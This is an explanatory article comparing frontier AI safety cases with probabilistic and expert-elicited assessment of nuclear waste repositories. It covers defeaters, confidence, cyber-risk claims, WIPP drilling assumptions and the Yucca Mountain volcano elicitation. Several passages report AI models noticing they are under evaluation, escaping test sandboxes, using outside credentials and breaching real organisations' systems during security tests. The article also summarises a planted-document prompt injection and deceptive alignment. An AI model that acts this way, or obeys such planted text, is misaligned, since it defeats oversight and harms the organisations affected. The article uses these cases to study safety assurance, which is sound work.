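# Assessing AI safety cases for conditions not yet observed: probabilistic and expert-elicited methods

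## What a safety case claims about conditions no one has tested

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation, rail and offshore oil write safety cases before major decisions, such as whether to put a system into service. A reviewer examines the argument, and a board or regulator then decides. More recently, researchers and some developers have begun to adapt the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

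Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the use of safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly followed fixed design rules, which critics thought gave them little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Some safety engineers object that an adequate case is very hard to write and review, so a poor one gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners think they work.

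Much of what an AI safety case must cover has not happened when the developer writes it. An unobserved condition is a circumstance that the safety claim covers but for which no test or operating record exists. Engineers who plan nuclear waste repositories face the same difficulty over thousands of years. They use performance assessment, a quantitative estimate of how the whole system will behave under future scenarios, which draws partly on expert judgement.

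### The parts of the argument

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case for a given application in a given environment. The environment includes who can use the system, what kind of access they have, and which safeguards are on. A case for a model that a company serves from its own computers does not cover the same model released for anyone to download.

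*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a common notation of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false. The top-level claim is the safety claim the whole case is meant to establish, for instance that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test such a broad claim directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until each one at the bottom is specific enough for evidence to support or count against it.

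Safety cases rely mostly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar and easier to measure, such as a score on a hacking exercise in place of success at real hacking. Decomposition depends on a side-claim that the parts cover everything, and substitution depends on a side-claim that the exercise resembles the real activity. Assumptions about unobserved conditions tend to be in these side-claims. For example, an evaluator can measure the score today but must judge whether the exercise resembles what attackers will do next year.

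A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or a step in the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, sort defeaters by which of these they challenge. Suppose a model fails a hacking exercise and the developer concludes that it cannot help criminals. News that a criminal has already used the model in a break-in would rebut the claim. Finding that the evaluators wrote poor prompts would undermine the evidence. Finding that the exercise left out a skill that matters in real attacks would undercut the inference, because the conclusion would not follow even if the score were accurate. Most doubts about unobserved conditions undercut the inference in this way.

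### Risk and confidence

Most safety cases make categorical claims, such as "no unacceptable risk". A more exact claim would be that a deployment carries at most a 1% chance per year of harm above $1 billion. Those two figures describe the risk, which is the probability and size of the harm. A reviewer might hold that claim with 95% confidence, meaning a 95% probability that the claim is true given the evidence.

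Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can attach 95% confidence to the prediction. That figure measures how reliable the forecasting is and adds no further claim about the weather.

Some arithmetic shows why a decision-maker needs both numbers. If the claim is true, the chance of harm is at most 1%. There is a 5% probability that the claim is false, and then the chance of harm is above 1% with no stated ceiling. In the worst case harm would be certain, and the overall probability would be

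0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595,

or about 6%. If the reviewer thinks that the chance of harm would be 10% should the claim prove false, the overall figure falls to at most 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0145, about 1.5%. In the worst case, five of the six percentage points come from doubt about the argument. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer has some choice here, because a weaker claim about risk is usually easier to hold with high confidence.

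Uncertainty also differs by source. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation between occasions. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same malicious request can fail once and succeed the next time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. An evaluator who does not know how often such requests succeed can run another thousand trials. In the example above, the 1% mainly expresses aleatory uncertainty and the 95% epistemic uncertainty. The two are not always easy to tell apart. Whether a criminal group will attack a certain hospital next year may look like chance to the developer, while the group already knows.

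### Four kinds of unobserved condition

Some events are too rare to appear in tests. In a sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of one in ten million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No developer can run a system long enough to observe a rate like that. The same limit applies to milder failures. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026) describes a test of GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI model built to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI placed easily breached services near the model's assigned target. The model left them alone in 99.93% of cases without its deployment safety instructions, and in 100% with them. A perfect score is consistent with either a failure rate of zero or a rate too low to show up in that number of trials.

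Users, tools and attackers also change after the test, and people outside the evaluation have different skills and software from the evaluators. Goemans and colleagues note that a state's hackers may train a model further on a private collection of software vulnerabilities, reaching a performance that no evaluator has seen. A less well-equipped attacker can build an agent, a program that lets the model use tools and act over many steps. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the capability limit low enough to leave room for such gains, which requires guessing how large they could be.

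The model itself or the software around it can also change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points to applications that run on another company's model. The supplier can update the model without notice, and the safety case then no longer describes the system in use. Filters change too. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with its model Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, but evidence about the old filters cannot establish that. Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer state in advance how much change the case allows for, such as one year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and write a new case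 once the system exceeds that limit.

Finally, a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own argument that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. The unobserved condition here is ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind do not show how the system behaves in it.

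Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software, on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The rate may have fallen because the newer model behaves better, because it recognizes tests better, or both, and the scores alone cannot show which. Anthropic therefore also uses monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, external testing and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings.

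### A cyber safety case with a seven-day claim

The template by Goemans and colleagues shows how a developer might handle some of these conditions. It uses an "inability" argument, in which the developer argues that the model is unable to cause serious harm even without safeguards. They mention two alternatives: a control argument, which relies on safeguards, and a trustworthiness argument, which relies on the model behaving well even though it could do harm.

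Goemans and colleagues state the top-level claim qualitatively, as "no unacceptable risk", because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical thresholds for frontier AI. Under the claim about cyber risk, they distinguish conventional attacks, which use known techniques, from novel attacks, which would use methods nobody yet knows.

For conventional attacks, the developer can list who might attack what, and how. One example is a person with some technical background but little knowledge of security who looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The concern is uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm. Evaluators test whether the model can break into a target and find a hidden string of text. They check whether the model would raise that person to the level of a professional with one to three years' experience. The developer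 must also show that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

Nobody can write such an exercise for an attack nobody has thought of, so the claim about novel attacks rests on what the developer will do after release. Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence of adequate monitoring, a protocol for revising the safety case when monitoring turns up something new, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. They record two defeaters: harm may spread faster than anyone can detect and respond to it, particularly when people run their own copies of an open-source model, and developers have strong incentives against shutting a product down.

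Goemans and colleagues set no deadlines. Barrett and colleagues added some in a hypothetical extension of the template, where the developer claims that it would detect a novel AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim has three sub-claims:

- incident monitoring detects every novel attack within one day;
- the developer updates the safety case within five days of detection;
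- the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

The days add up to seven only with a side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay. On this schedule, the system can stay in service for six days after someone detects the attack. Barrett and colleagues pair the schedule with a claim that a novel AI-enabled attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days. In the example, they base that figure on past novel attacks, none of which caused a larger loss in the seven days after its detection. This substitutes past attacks for AI-enabled ones, and the periods do not quite match, because the developer's seven days include the day allowed for detection.

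Barrett and colleagues think the doubt about the one-day detection claim is likely to stand, because attackers try to stay hidden and have sometimes exploited a weakness for long periods before anyone noticed. A case from 2026 also supports this doubt. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of its transcripts that it began only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar event. These were accidents in testing, so they do not measure how quickly a company would notice a criminal's attack. But Anthropic already held the transcripts, which ought to have made detection easier.

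The claim that the system will be offline within a day is a forecast of what the company's executives will do. Barrett and colleagues say the evaluator has to judge how probable it is that executives would follow the emergency protocol, given what they would lose by doing so. The evidence in their example is a successful drill, together with a side-claim that the drill represents real conditions. A drill can show that engineers are able to withdraw the model in a day, but not that a chief executive would give the order while customers depend on the product and the evidence of harm is still in dispute. Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater at this point. No test of the model provides evidence about the executive's decision, and a company facing its first such attack has no record of similar decisions from which to calculate a frequency.

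### What has become of the inability premise

The premise that the model lacks dangerous cyber ability no longer holds for the strongest systems. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's scale. Infobae explains that this rating means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected real systems without human help. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and that it helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The counts are OpenAI's own, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified the 81 as high severity and has begun to release fixes.

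OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during internal evaluations, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Given this incident, a safety case cannot claim that these models are harmless "even absent safeguards."

Developers now rely on other arguments. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This is a trustworthiness argument, and the restricted access adds an element of control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, one for general use with extra safeguards and one limited to vetted users. Part of the older argument remains for novel attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports "no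 indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". This finding comes from a set of evaluations and is weaker than a demonstration that the model cannot develop them.

The template can still be used when its premise of inability no longer holds. Its argument about novel attacks rests on monitoring, revision and shutdown rather than inability, so a developer could make the same seven-day claim about a far more capable model. A wrong claim could then do more harm. The attack has not happened, the model may have changed by the time it does, and the executives have not yet faced the decision. What would justify believing such a claim before those conditions arise?

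## How nuclear waste repositories are assessed thousands of years ahead

For decades, engineers who plan nuclear waste repositories have had to justify claims about conditions they cannot yet observe. A repository is a set of tunnels, usually 250 to 1,000 metres underground, where workers place radioactive waste before sealing the site. Birkholzer, Houseworth and Tsang explain in *Geologic Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* that the repository must keep the waste isolated for hundreds of thousands of years without anyone monitoring the site.

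The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) lies about 650 metres down in a salt formation near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It takes transuranic waste, which contains plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium but gives off little heat. The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs WIPP and writes its performance assessment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the limits and reviews the assessment.

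In March 2024 DOE asked to use two new panels, or blocks of disposal rooms, in addition to the original ten. It supported the request with an assessment of a 19-panel repository, which included seven panels that DOE itself had not yet approved. EPA found that this assessment did not match the decision it had to make and required one for a 12-panel repository. EPA reviewed the new assessment and approved the request (EPA, 2025).

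### The limit and the standard of proof

WIPP's limits come from Part 191 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations (40 CFR 191) and apply to total releases over the 10,000 years after disposal. Under EPA's *Containment requirements* (2006), these releases must have less than one chance in 10 of exceeding a set quantity, and less than one chance in 1,000 of exceeding ten times that quantity.

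The set quantity differs from one radionuclide (a radioactive variety of an element) to another, so DOE adds up fractions of the limits. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, gives the method. DOE divides the amount of each radionuclide released over 10,000 years by the limit for that radionuclide, then sums the results:

R = Q₁/L₁ + Q₂/L₂ + … + Qₙ/Lₙ,

where Q is the amount released and L is the limit. If half the permitted amount of plutonium and a fifth of the permitted amount of americium escaped, R would be 0.7. The law then requires the probability that R exceeds 1 to be below 0.1, and the probability that R exceeds 10 to be below 0.001.

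EPA scales these limits to the amount of waste, so a larger repository may release more. This avoids rewarding a country for splitting its waste among many small sites (Swift, 2016, *Safety assessment for deep geological disposal of high-level radioactive waste*). Most other standards limit the radiation dose or the health risk to a person. For Yucca Mountain in Nevada, once the proposed site for US high-level waste, EPA set a limit of 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years and 1 millisievert a year from then up to one million years. People receive roughly 2 to 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources.

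DOE must show a "reasonable expectation", based on the record before the agency, that WIPP will stay within its limits. EPA does not require proof, which it writes "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word" over such long periods. The one-in-10 and one-in-1,000 figures describe the risk, while "reasonable expectation" is how confident EPA needs to be in the claim about that risk. EPA does not attach an overall probability to "reasonable expectation".

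### From a list of possibilities to a set of models

Analysts begin by listing everything that might affect the repository. They sort the entries into features (such as a layer of water-bearing rock), events (such as an earthquake) and processes (such as the corrosion of steel drums). Swift thinks the label matters little as long as someone evaluates the entry.

The analysts then screen the list, and may drop an entry if it is too unlikely or if leaving it out would not significantly change the result. For WIPP, an event is too unlikely if it has less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years, according to guidance that CustomsMobile reproduces. Swift gives the threshold for Yucca Mountain as one in 100 million per year, which is the same average rate.

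Nobody can prove that the list is complete, so analysts document how they searched and why they excluded any entries they dropped. A reviewer who thinks of another hazard can then check whether they considered it. In DOE's 2019 assessment, for example, EPA found that several entries on natural conditions left out newer information, such as underground data that companies had collected since DOE's first application in 1996. EPA expected few if any screening decisions to change, but told DOE to keep the list up to date.

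Analysts use the remaining entries to build scenarios, each describing one way the repository and its surroundings could develop. They cannot model every future, so they choose a small number to represent the rest. At WIPP, the scenarios differ in whether a borehole enters the waste, whether it also strikes pressurised brine (very salty water) in the rock below, and how much potash people have mined nearby.

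Separate computer models then represent each part of the repository and its surroundings. In the 1996 assessment, one model calculated how gas and brine would move through the disposal rooms and the salt. Others calculated how much radioactive material the brine would carry, how much a drill would bring to the surface, and how contaminated water would travel through the Culebra, a layer of rock above the repository. DOE linked the main models so that the output of one became the input of the next. It ran some slower models separately, such as the one for salt creeping into the rooms, and fed their results into the linked models. Swift describes the linked model as a compromise, because a fully detailed one would take too long to run hundreds or thousands of times.

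The models now show waste escaping in four ways:

- a drill brings solid waste up the borehole;
- high pressure in the disposal rooms forces loose waste into the borehole and up to the surface;
- high pressure drives contaminated brine up to the surface;
- contaminated brine rises into the Culebra and flows sideways to the boundary of the site.

All four begin with someone accidentally drilling into the repository. The calculated risk at WIPP therefore depends heavily on what people will do in the future, which is the part geologists can say least about.

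### Sampling the uncertainty and reading the curve

Many inputs are uncertain, such as the rate at which steel corrodes in brine. Analysts give each of these inputs a probability distribution, and a computer draws one value from each distribution. DOE draws 100 sets of values and does this three times, making 300 sets. For each set, the computer simulates 10,000 futures that differ in chance events, such as when and where people drill, for a total of three million simulated futures.

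This arrangement separates epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. The steel has a real corrosion rate that DOE does not know exactly, so the rate varies between the 300 sets. The date of the next borehole is a matter of chance as far as DOE can tell, so it varies between the 10,000 futures within a set.

Each set of values produces one curve. The horizontal axis shows the size of the release, R, and the vertical axis shows the share of futures with a larger release. If 600 of the 10,000 futures had releases above 0.05, the curve's height at 0.05 would be 0.06. Engineers call this a complementary cumulative distribution function. The legal limits are two points on the chart, one at a release of 1 and a probability of 0.1, the other at a release of 10 and a probability of 0.001. A curve complies if it passes below both.

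DOE averages the curves and compares the mean curve with the limits. The assessment of 12 panels gave these results:

| Probability of a larger release | Release on the mean curve | 95% confidence interval | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.061 | 0.056 to 0.068 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.67 | 10 |

The mean curve is below the first limit by a factor of about 16 and below the second by a factor of about 18. None of the 300 individual curves exceeded either limit.

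EPA also regulates how many curves DOE must produce. As the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces the rule, the highest curve must have at least a 95% probability of exceeding the 99th percentile of all the curves that the method could generate. Any one curve has a 0.99 probability of falling below that percentile. If the draws are independent, the probability that all n curves fall below it is 0.99ⁿ, so DOE needs

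1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95,

which requires at least 299 curves. DOE's 300 are just enough.

The same rule requires 95% statistical confidence that the mean curve meets the limits. This is much narrower than confidence in a safety claim, because it accounts only for the possibility that another 300 draws would have given a different mean. DOE could narrow the interval with more draws, but that would not correct a badly chosen distribution, a missing process or a wrong assumption about drilling.

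### Future drilling and other unmeasured quantities

Nobody can measure how often people will drill in New Mexico in the year 7000, so EPA set the assumptions by regulation. Under EPA's *Consideration of drilling events in performance assessments* (2006), DOE counts the deep holes drilled in the Delaware Basin around the repository over the previous 100 years and assumes that drilling will continue at the same average rate, at random times and places, for 10,000 years. DOE must also assume that drillers will keep using present methods and that accidental intrusion while drilling for resources is the most severe form of human intrusion. According to EPA's *CARD 33* (1998), DOE assumed lower drilling rates for the first 700 years in its first application.

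The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, fixes the probability of mining at one in 100 for each century, which gives a 63% chance of mining over 10,000 years (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Mining can let water flow faster through the Culebra. In the 12-panel assessment, the median time for water starting above the original panels to reach the site boundary is about 22,000 years if people mine only outside the site and about 5,200 years if they also mine inside it.

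Nobody has evidence that drilling will continue at this rate for 10,000 years, or that it will stop when the oil runs out. The regulation lets DOE finish the calculation and avoids a dispute that neither side could win. But the top-level claim is then only that WIPP will probably comply if people keep drilling about as often, and in about the same way, as they did in the past century.

For some other quantities, DOE chose a pessimistic value. The salt around WIPP contains thin layers of other rock, through which contaminated brine could seep. These layers might hold back some of the radioactive material, but in 1996 DOE assumed they would hold back none. Even with this assumption, little material escaped by this route in the calculations. Swift explains that DOE therefore did not need an experimental programme to measure the effect.

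It can be hard to tell which value of a parameter is pessimistic. Swift gives the example of faster water flow through a repository, which may carry away more waste but may also cool the metal containers and make them last longer. A similar problem arises at WIPP with steel, which produces hydrogen as it corrodes. More steel means more gas early on, and the higher pressure can force more waste up a borehole, but it can also keep brine out, leaving less contaminated brine to escape. DOE assumed 11.2 square metres of steel surface per cubic metre of repository, a figure from the smaller ten-panel design. EPA calculated 10.1 for the larger design and used that figure when it ran the model again.

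### Ten experts on a volcano

Magma could rise into the repository at Yucca Mountain. The region has small volcanoes, but too few eruptions have occurred there to give a reliable rate. DOE therefore sponsored a study based on expert judgement, which Coppersmith and Perman (1996) describe in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*.

Ten experts attended workshops, visited nearby volcanoes and heard other specialists defend competing theories. Each expert then gave judgements in an individual interview, documented the reasons, saw what the judgements implied and could revise them. The experts estimated where eruptions might occur, how often, and how far the magma might spread underground, and gave weights to the alternatives, so they did not have to guess the final probability directly. The study team calculated a distribution for each expert and averaged the ten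 distributions with equal weights.

The mean annual probability that magma would enter the repository was 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 67 million. The 90% interval ran from 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁸, a ninety-fold range. Later summaries give the mean as 1.6 or 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. The experts' individual means ran from 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁸, so the highest was about twenty times the lowest.

This spread matters because the screening threshold is 1 × 10⁻⁸ a year. Four of the ten experts gave mean estimates below it, and on those estimates alone, analysts could have left magma out of the assessment. The average of all ten was above the threshold, but the two highest estimates accounted for more than 40% of the total. Without those two experts, the mean would have been about 1.03 × 10⁻⁸, just above the threshold.

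Coppersmith and Perman tested whether a different panel would have reached a different answer. They drew 1,000 simulated panels from the original ten experts, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The results were stable enough that they expected a repeat study to produce no significant difference. Disagreement between experts accounted for only about a third of the variance. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, the largest part of which was due to estimating an eruption rate from so few eruptions. Adding experts would have done little to reduce that uncertainty. The simulation also assumed that the ten were representative of qualified volcanologists and that the data stayed the same.

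Random sampling alone would rarely produce such an event. At the panel's mean probability, 10,000 simulated futures of 10,000 years each would include only one or two in which magma reached the repository. Swift explains that most analysts give a rare major event its own scenario. They assume it happens, simulate the consequences many times and weight the results by the event's probability.

### The objection that nobody can verify the models

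In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) objected to calling such models "verified" or "validated". They argued that verifying a model means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system where everything relevant is known. A rock formation is an open system because water, heat and people can enter it, and geologists know its properties only from samples. Even when a prediction matches an observation, two errors may have cancelled out, or a different model might match just as well. Agreement with observations therefore confirms a model to some degree but cannot establish that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues still thought models were useful, particularly for challenging what scientists believed.

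Tests of whether software runs correctly can miss errors in its input data, as happened at WIPP. DOE checked that new versions of its software produced results within limits set in advance, and EPA approved the software. But EPA had rejected DOE's figures for how easily some radioactive elements dissolve in brine. Inconsistent entries in a chemical database had made one group of these elements look much less soluble. In EPA's own calculations, the group was 8 to 13 times as soluble, depending on the brine.

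The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, answered this kind of objection in its 1999 report *Confidence in the Long-term Safety of Deep Geological Repositories*. The agency accepted that nobody can prove long-term safety, but argued that a decision does not require a verified model. It said a safety case should give enough confidence for the next decision, such as whether to investigate a site further or start building. The developer lists the unresolved questions, plans work on them and prepares a new safety case for the following decision. This is a good answer for errors that someone can discover while the repository is still open. DOE can keep counting boreholes and measuring how steel corrodes, but it cannot check the predicted release after 9,000 years.

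Partly for this reason, repository safety cases include arguments that depend less on the full model. The main one is that a repository has several barriers. Birkholzer and colleagues describe solid waste forms that dissolve slowly, metal containers, clay or crushed salt packed around the containers, and the rock itself. If one barrier performs worse than expected, the others should compensate. But a single borehole can pass through the rock, the salt and the container. Engineers call this a common cause, one condition that makes several safeguards fail together.

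Developers also point to natural analogues, which are deposits that resemble a repository and have lasted far longer than any laboratory experiment could run. At Cigar Lake in Canada, a uranium deposit more than a billion years old lies over 400 metres underground, surrounded by clay, with almost no trace of it at the surface. However, geologists cannot find deposits that have leaked away, so the surviving ones make isolation look more common than it is.

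A third kind of argument is a simple bounding calculation, like the one for the rock layers at WIPP. If the release stays low even when a barrier does nothing, a reader can accept the conclusion without trusting a detailed model of that barrier. Swift warns that combining pessimistic assumptions can hide how the repository works and make it look much worse than it is, but he sees a place for them even in a fully probabilistic assessment.

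### What happened when new data arrived

The estimate for Yucca Mountain changed after a 1999 aerial magnetic survey suggested there might be more buried volcanoes than the experts had allowed for. *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith, Jenni and colleagues) describes how the project reconvened the panel and restarted the whole elicitation. Meanwhile, geologists drilled into several of the magnetic anomalies to identify and date them.

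Many of the findings were reassuring. According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008), most of the buried volcanic rock dated from the Miocene, which ended about five million years ago. The youngest buried group was about 3.9 million years old and lay 20 to 25 kilometres to the south. No eruptions had occurred east of the mountain since the Miocene.

Yet the new distribution was wider than the old one. Its 90% interval ran from about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁷ a year, so the upper end had roughly doubled. The mean rose slightly and the median fell slightly. Coppersmith and Perman had led readers to expect a small change in the mean. The experts now knew more about the buried volcanoes, but they also considered a broader range of theories about where and when volcanoes form. The wider interval suggests the first panel had underestimated how high the probability might be.

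At WIPP, the assumed drilling rate changed much more. The rate is meant to hold for 10,000 years, but DOE updates its count of boreholes every year. By 2024 the rate was 153.4 deep boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, or about one every 65 years. This is more than three times the rate in the first application, made less than 30 years earlier. Some of the latest increase comes from DOE now counting a share of wells of unknown depth as deep, when it used to treat them as shallow.

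DOE's 12-panel assessment still used the drilling rate from 2019. EPA therefore ran the model again with the 2024 rate, its own estimates of solubility and several other corrections. The higher drilling rate directly increased the amount of solid waste that drills brought up. High pressure also forced out more waste, and more escaped in brine. Total releases remained below both limits, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

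EPA relied on this second calculation to settle its concerns about DOE's inputs. DOE's drilling forecast had proved wrong, but its original result was so far below the limits that the repository could still comply after the drilling rate more than tripled and the estimated solubility of some elements rose about tenfold. EPA notes that Congress requires it to decide again every five years, for as long as WIPP operates, whether the site complies. EPA expected DOE's next application by 26 November 2026.

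## Listing future conditions and deciding how each quantity gets a value

The regulations for WIPP specify what DOE has to show: how large a release, over what period and with what probability. AI developers have much less guidance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to model risks with "state of the art" methods without defining those methods. A developer therefore has to write its own claim before anyone can assess it.

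### Wording a claim that someone can assess

The seven-day claim in the cyber example leaves a lot open, such as which version of the model it covers and who can use it. A fuller version might read:

> From 1 January to 31 December 2027, version 3 of the model has at most a 1% probability of enabling an attack that causes more than $1 billion of damage within seven days. The developer runs the model on its own servers for vetted business customers, with web access and the current filters. The claim ends if the developer changes the model, filters or tools, admits other customers, or learns that someone has copied the model.

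The claim covers the tools and filters as well as the model because, as Jackson and colleagues explain, the risk comes from the whole system. The period matters because a 1% chance each year becomes a chance of about 5% over five years. "Enabling" also needs a definition, since criminals would carry out some attacks without AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first estimate the damage that attackers would do with little or no AI, then estimate how much the model adds. A claim should state whether its limit applies to the total or only to what the model adds.

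The measure of harm can also mislead. Murray and colleagues give an example of a claim about expected annual damage, the average over possible outcomes. A certain loss of $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected damage, but a government would prepare for them very differently. The sample claim avoids this problem by giving a probability of exceeding a stated amount, as the WIPP limits do.

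Numbers also make wrong claims easier to detect. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, a reviewer can see that something is wrong with the prediction, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute.

The last sentence of the sample claim lists the changes that end it. Workshop participants suggested other events that should prompt a review, including a new kind of attack, new test results or the failure of a central assumption. Most thought reviewing on a fixed schedule was not enough.

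A developer can make a claim easier to defend by narrowing it. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that safety cases may describe a convenient setting narrower than the one in which people will use the system. The sample claim covers vetted customers, so a criminal who steals a customer's password may fall outside it, even though the damage would be just as real. A reviewer should therefore ask what the wording excludes and whether another claim covers it.

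### How AI assessors build a list of scenarios

Repository analysts start from a list of features, events and processes. Wisakanto and colleagues offer AI assessors a similar starting point, a taxonomy with four main categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or reasoning;
- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of software flaws or biology;
- affordances, meaning the inputs, connections and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access;
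- impact domains, the parts of society or nature where harm occurs.

Each category divides into narrower levels, down to individual hazards. The taxonomy includes examples of these, but assessors have to add hazards specific to their system. To find them, they take one characteristic at a time and ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm the system could cause by doing something well, such as breaking into a network, or by failing, such as missing a warning. They can also examine pairs of characteristics that are dangerous only in combination.

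Assessors then trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working both forward from the system and backward from the harm. For example, a model might find an unknown flaw, a customer might use that flaw to enter a software supplier's network, and the supplier's next update might spread the attack to hospitals. To work backward, an assessor could start with $1 billion of damage in a week, which would probably require either a few very large victims or thousands of smaller ones. Reaching thousands so quickly might require a shared supplier or a self-copying program, so the assessor looks for ways the model could help with either.

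Some routes to harm require no hacking skill from the model. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in the collection that an AI system searches. The system later retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. An evaluator who tested only the model's ability to break into computers would miss this route.

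Murray and colleagues build a shorter list that is easier to quantify. They classify cyberattacks by who attacks, what they attack and how, then choose representative combinations. For each one they estimate four factors, which give:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $20 million. The expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.01 × $20 million = $40 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by 50%, the damage would rise about fivefold, to roughly $200 million a year, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. An evaluator who measured only the success rate would see a 50% increase.

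Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad coverage, even if the answers are less precise. Murray and colleagues think this approach produces a systematic but potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios. They describe their own method as designed to map all possible scenarios, but also write that the range of risks is too large to model in full. In practice, their total depends on how well the chosen scenarios represent the rest.

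Risk models can also become outdated. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models show a likely attack against defenders who behave in an assumed way. Real defenders adapt and attackers respond, so one representative attack may not cover even a single year. Analysts can add these reactions to the model, which introduces many more uncertain quantities, or keep the model simple and replace it often.

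### A case study that starts from hazards

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on tests shortly before release. They compare this with aviation, where aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

Their sample safety case claims, at the top level, that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It addresses two hazardous events, which are deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones, and the ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the developer must give evidence of controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

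Feakins and colleagues sketch how this might work for weapons. The model learns dangerous information from its training data, and the developer can't remove all of it because the data are too extensive. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Since this training is imperfect, the developer also has the model reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains.

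This approach extends the list of conditions to decisions made long before release and gives reviewers a record of what the developer tried at each stage. But the case study covers only two of many possible hazards, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. Even perfect control of both would not show that the system has no catastrophic impact.

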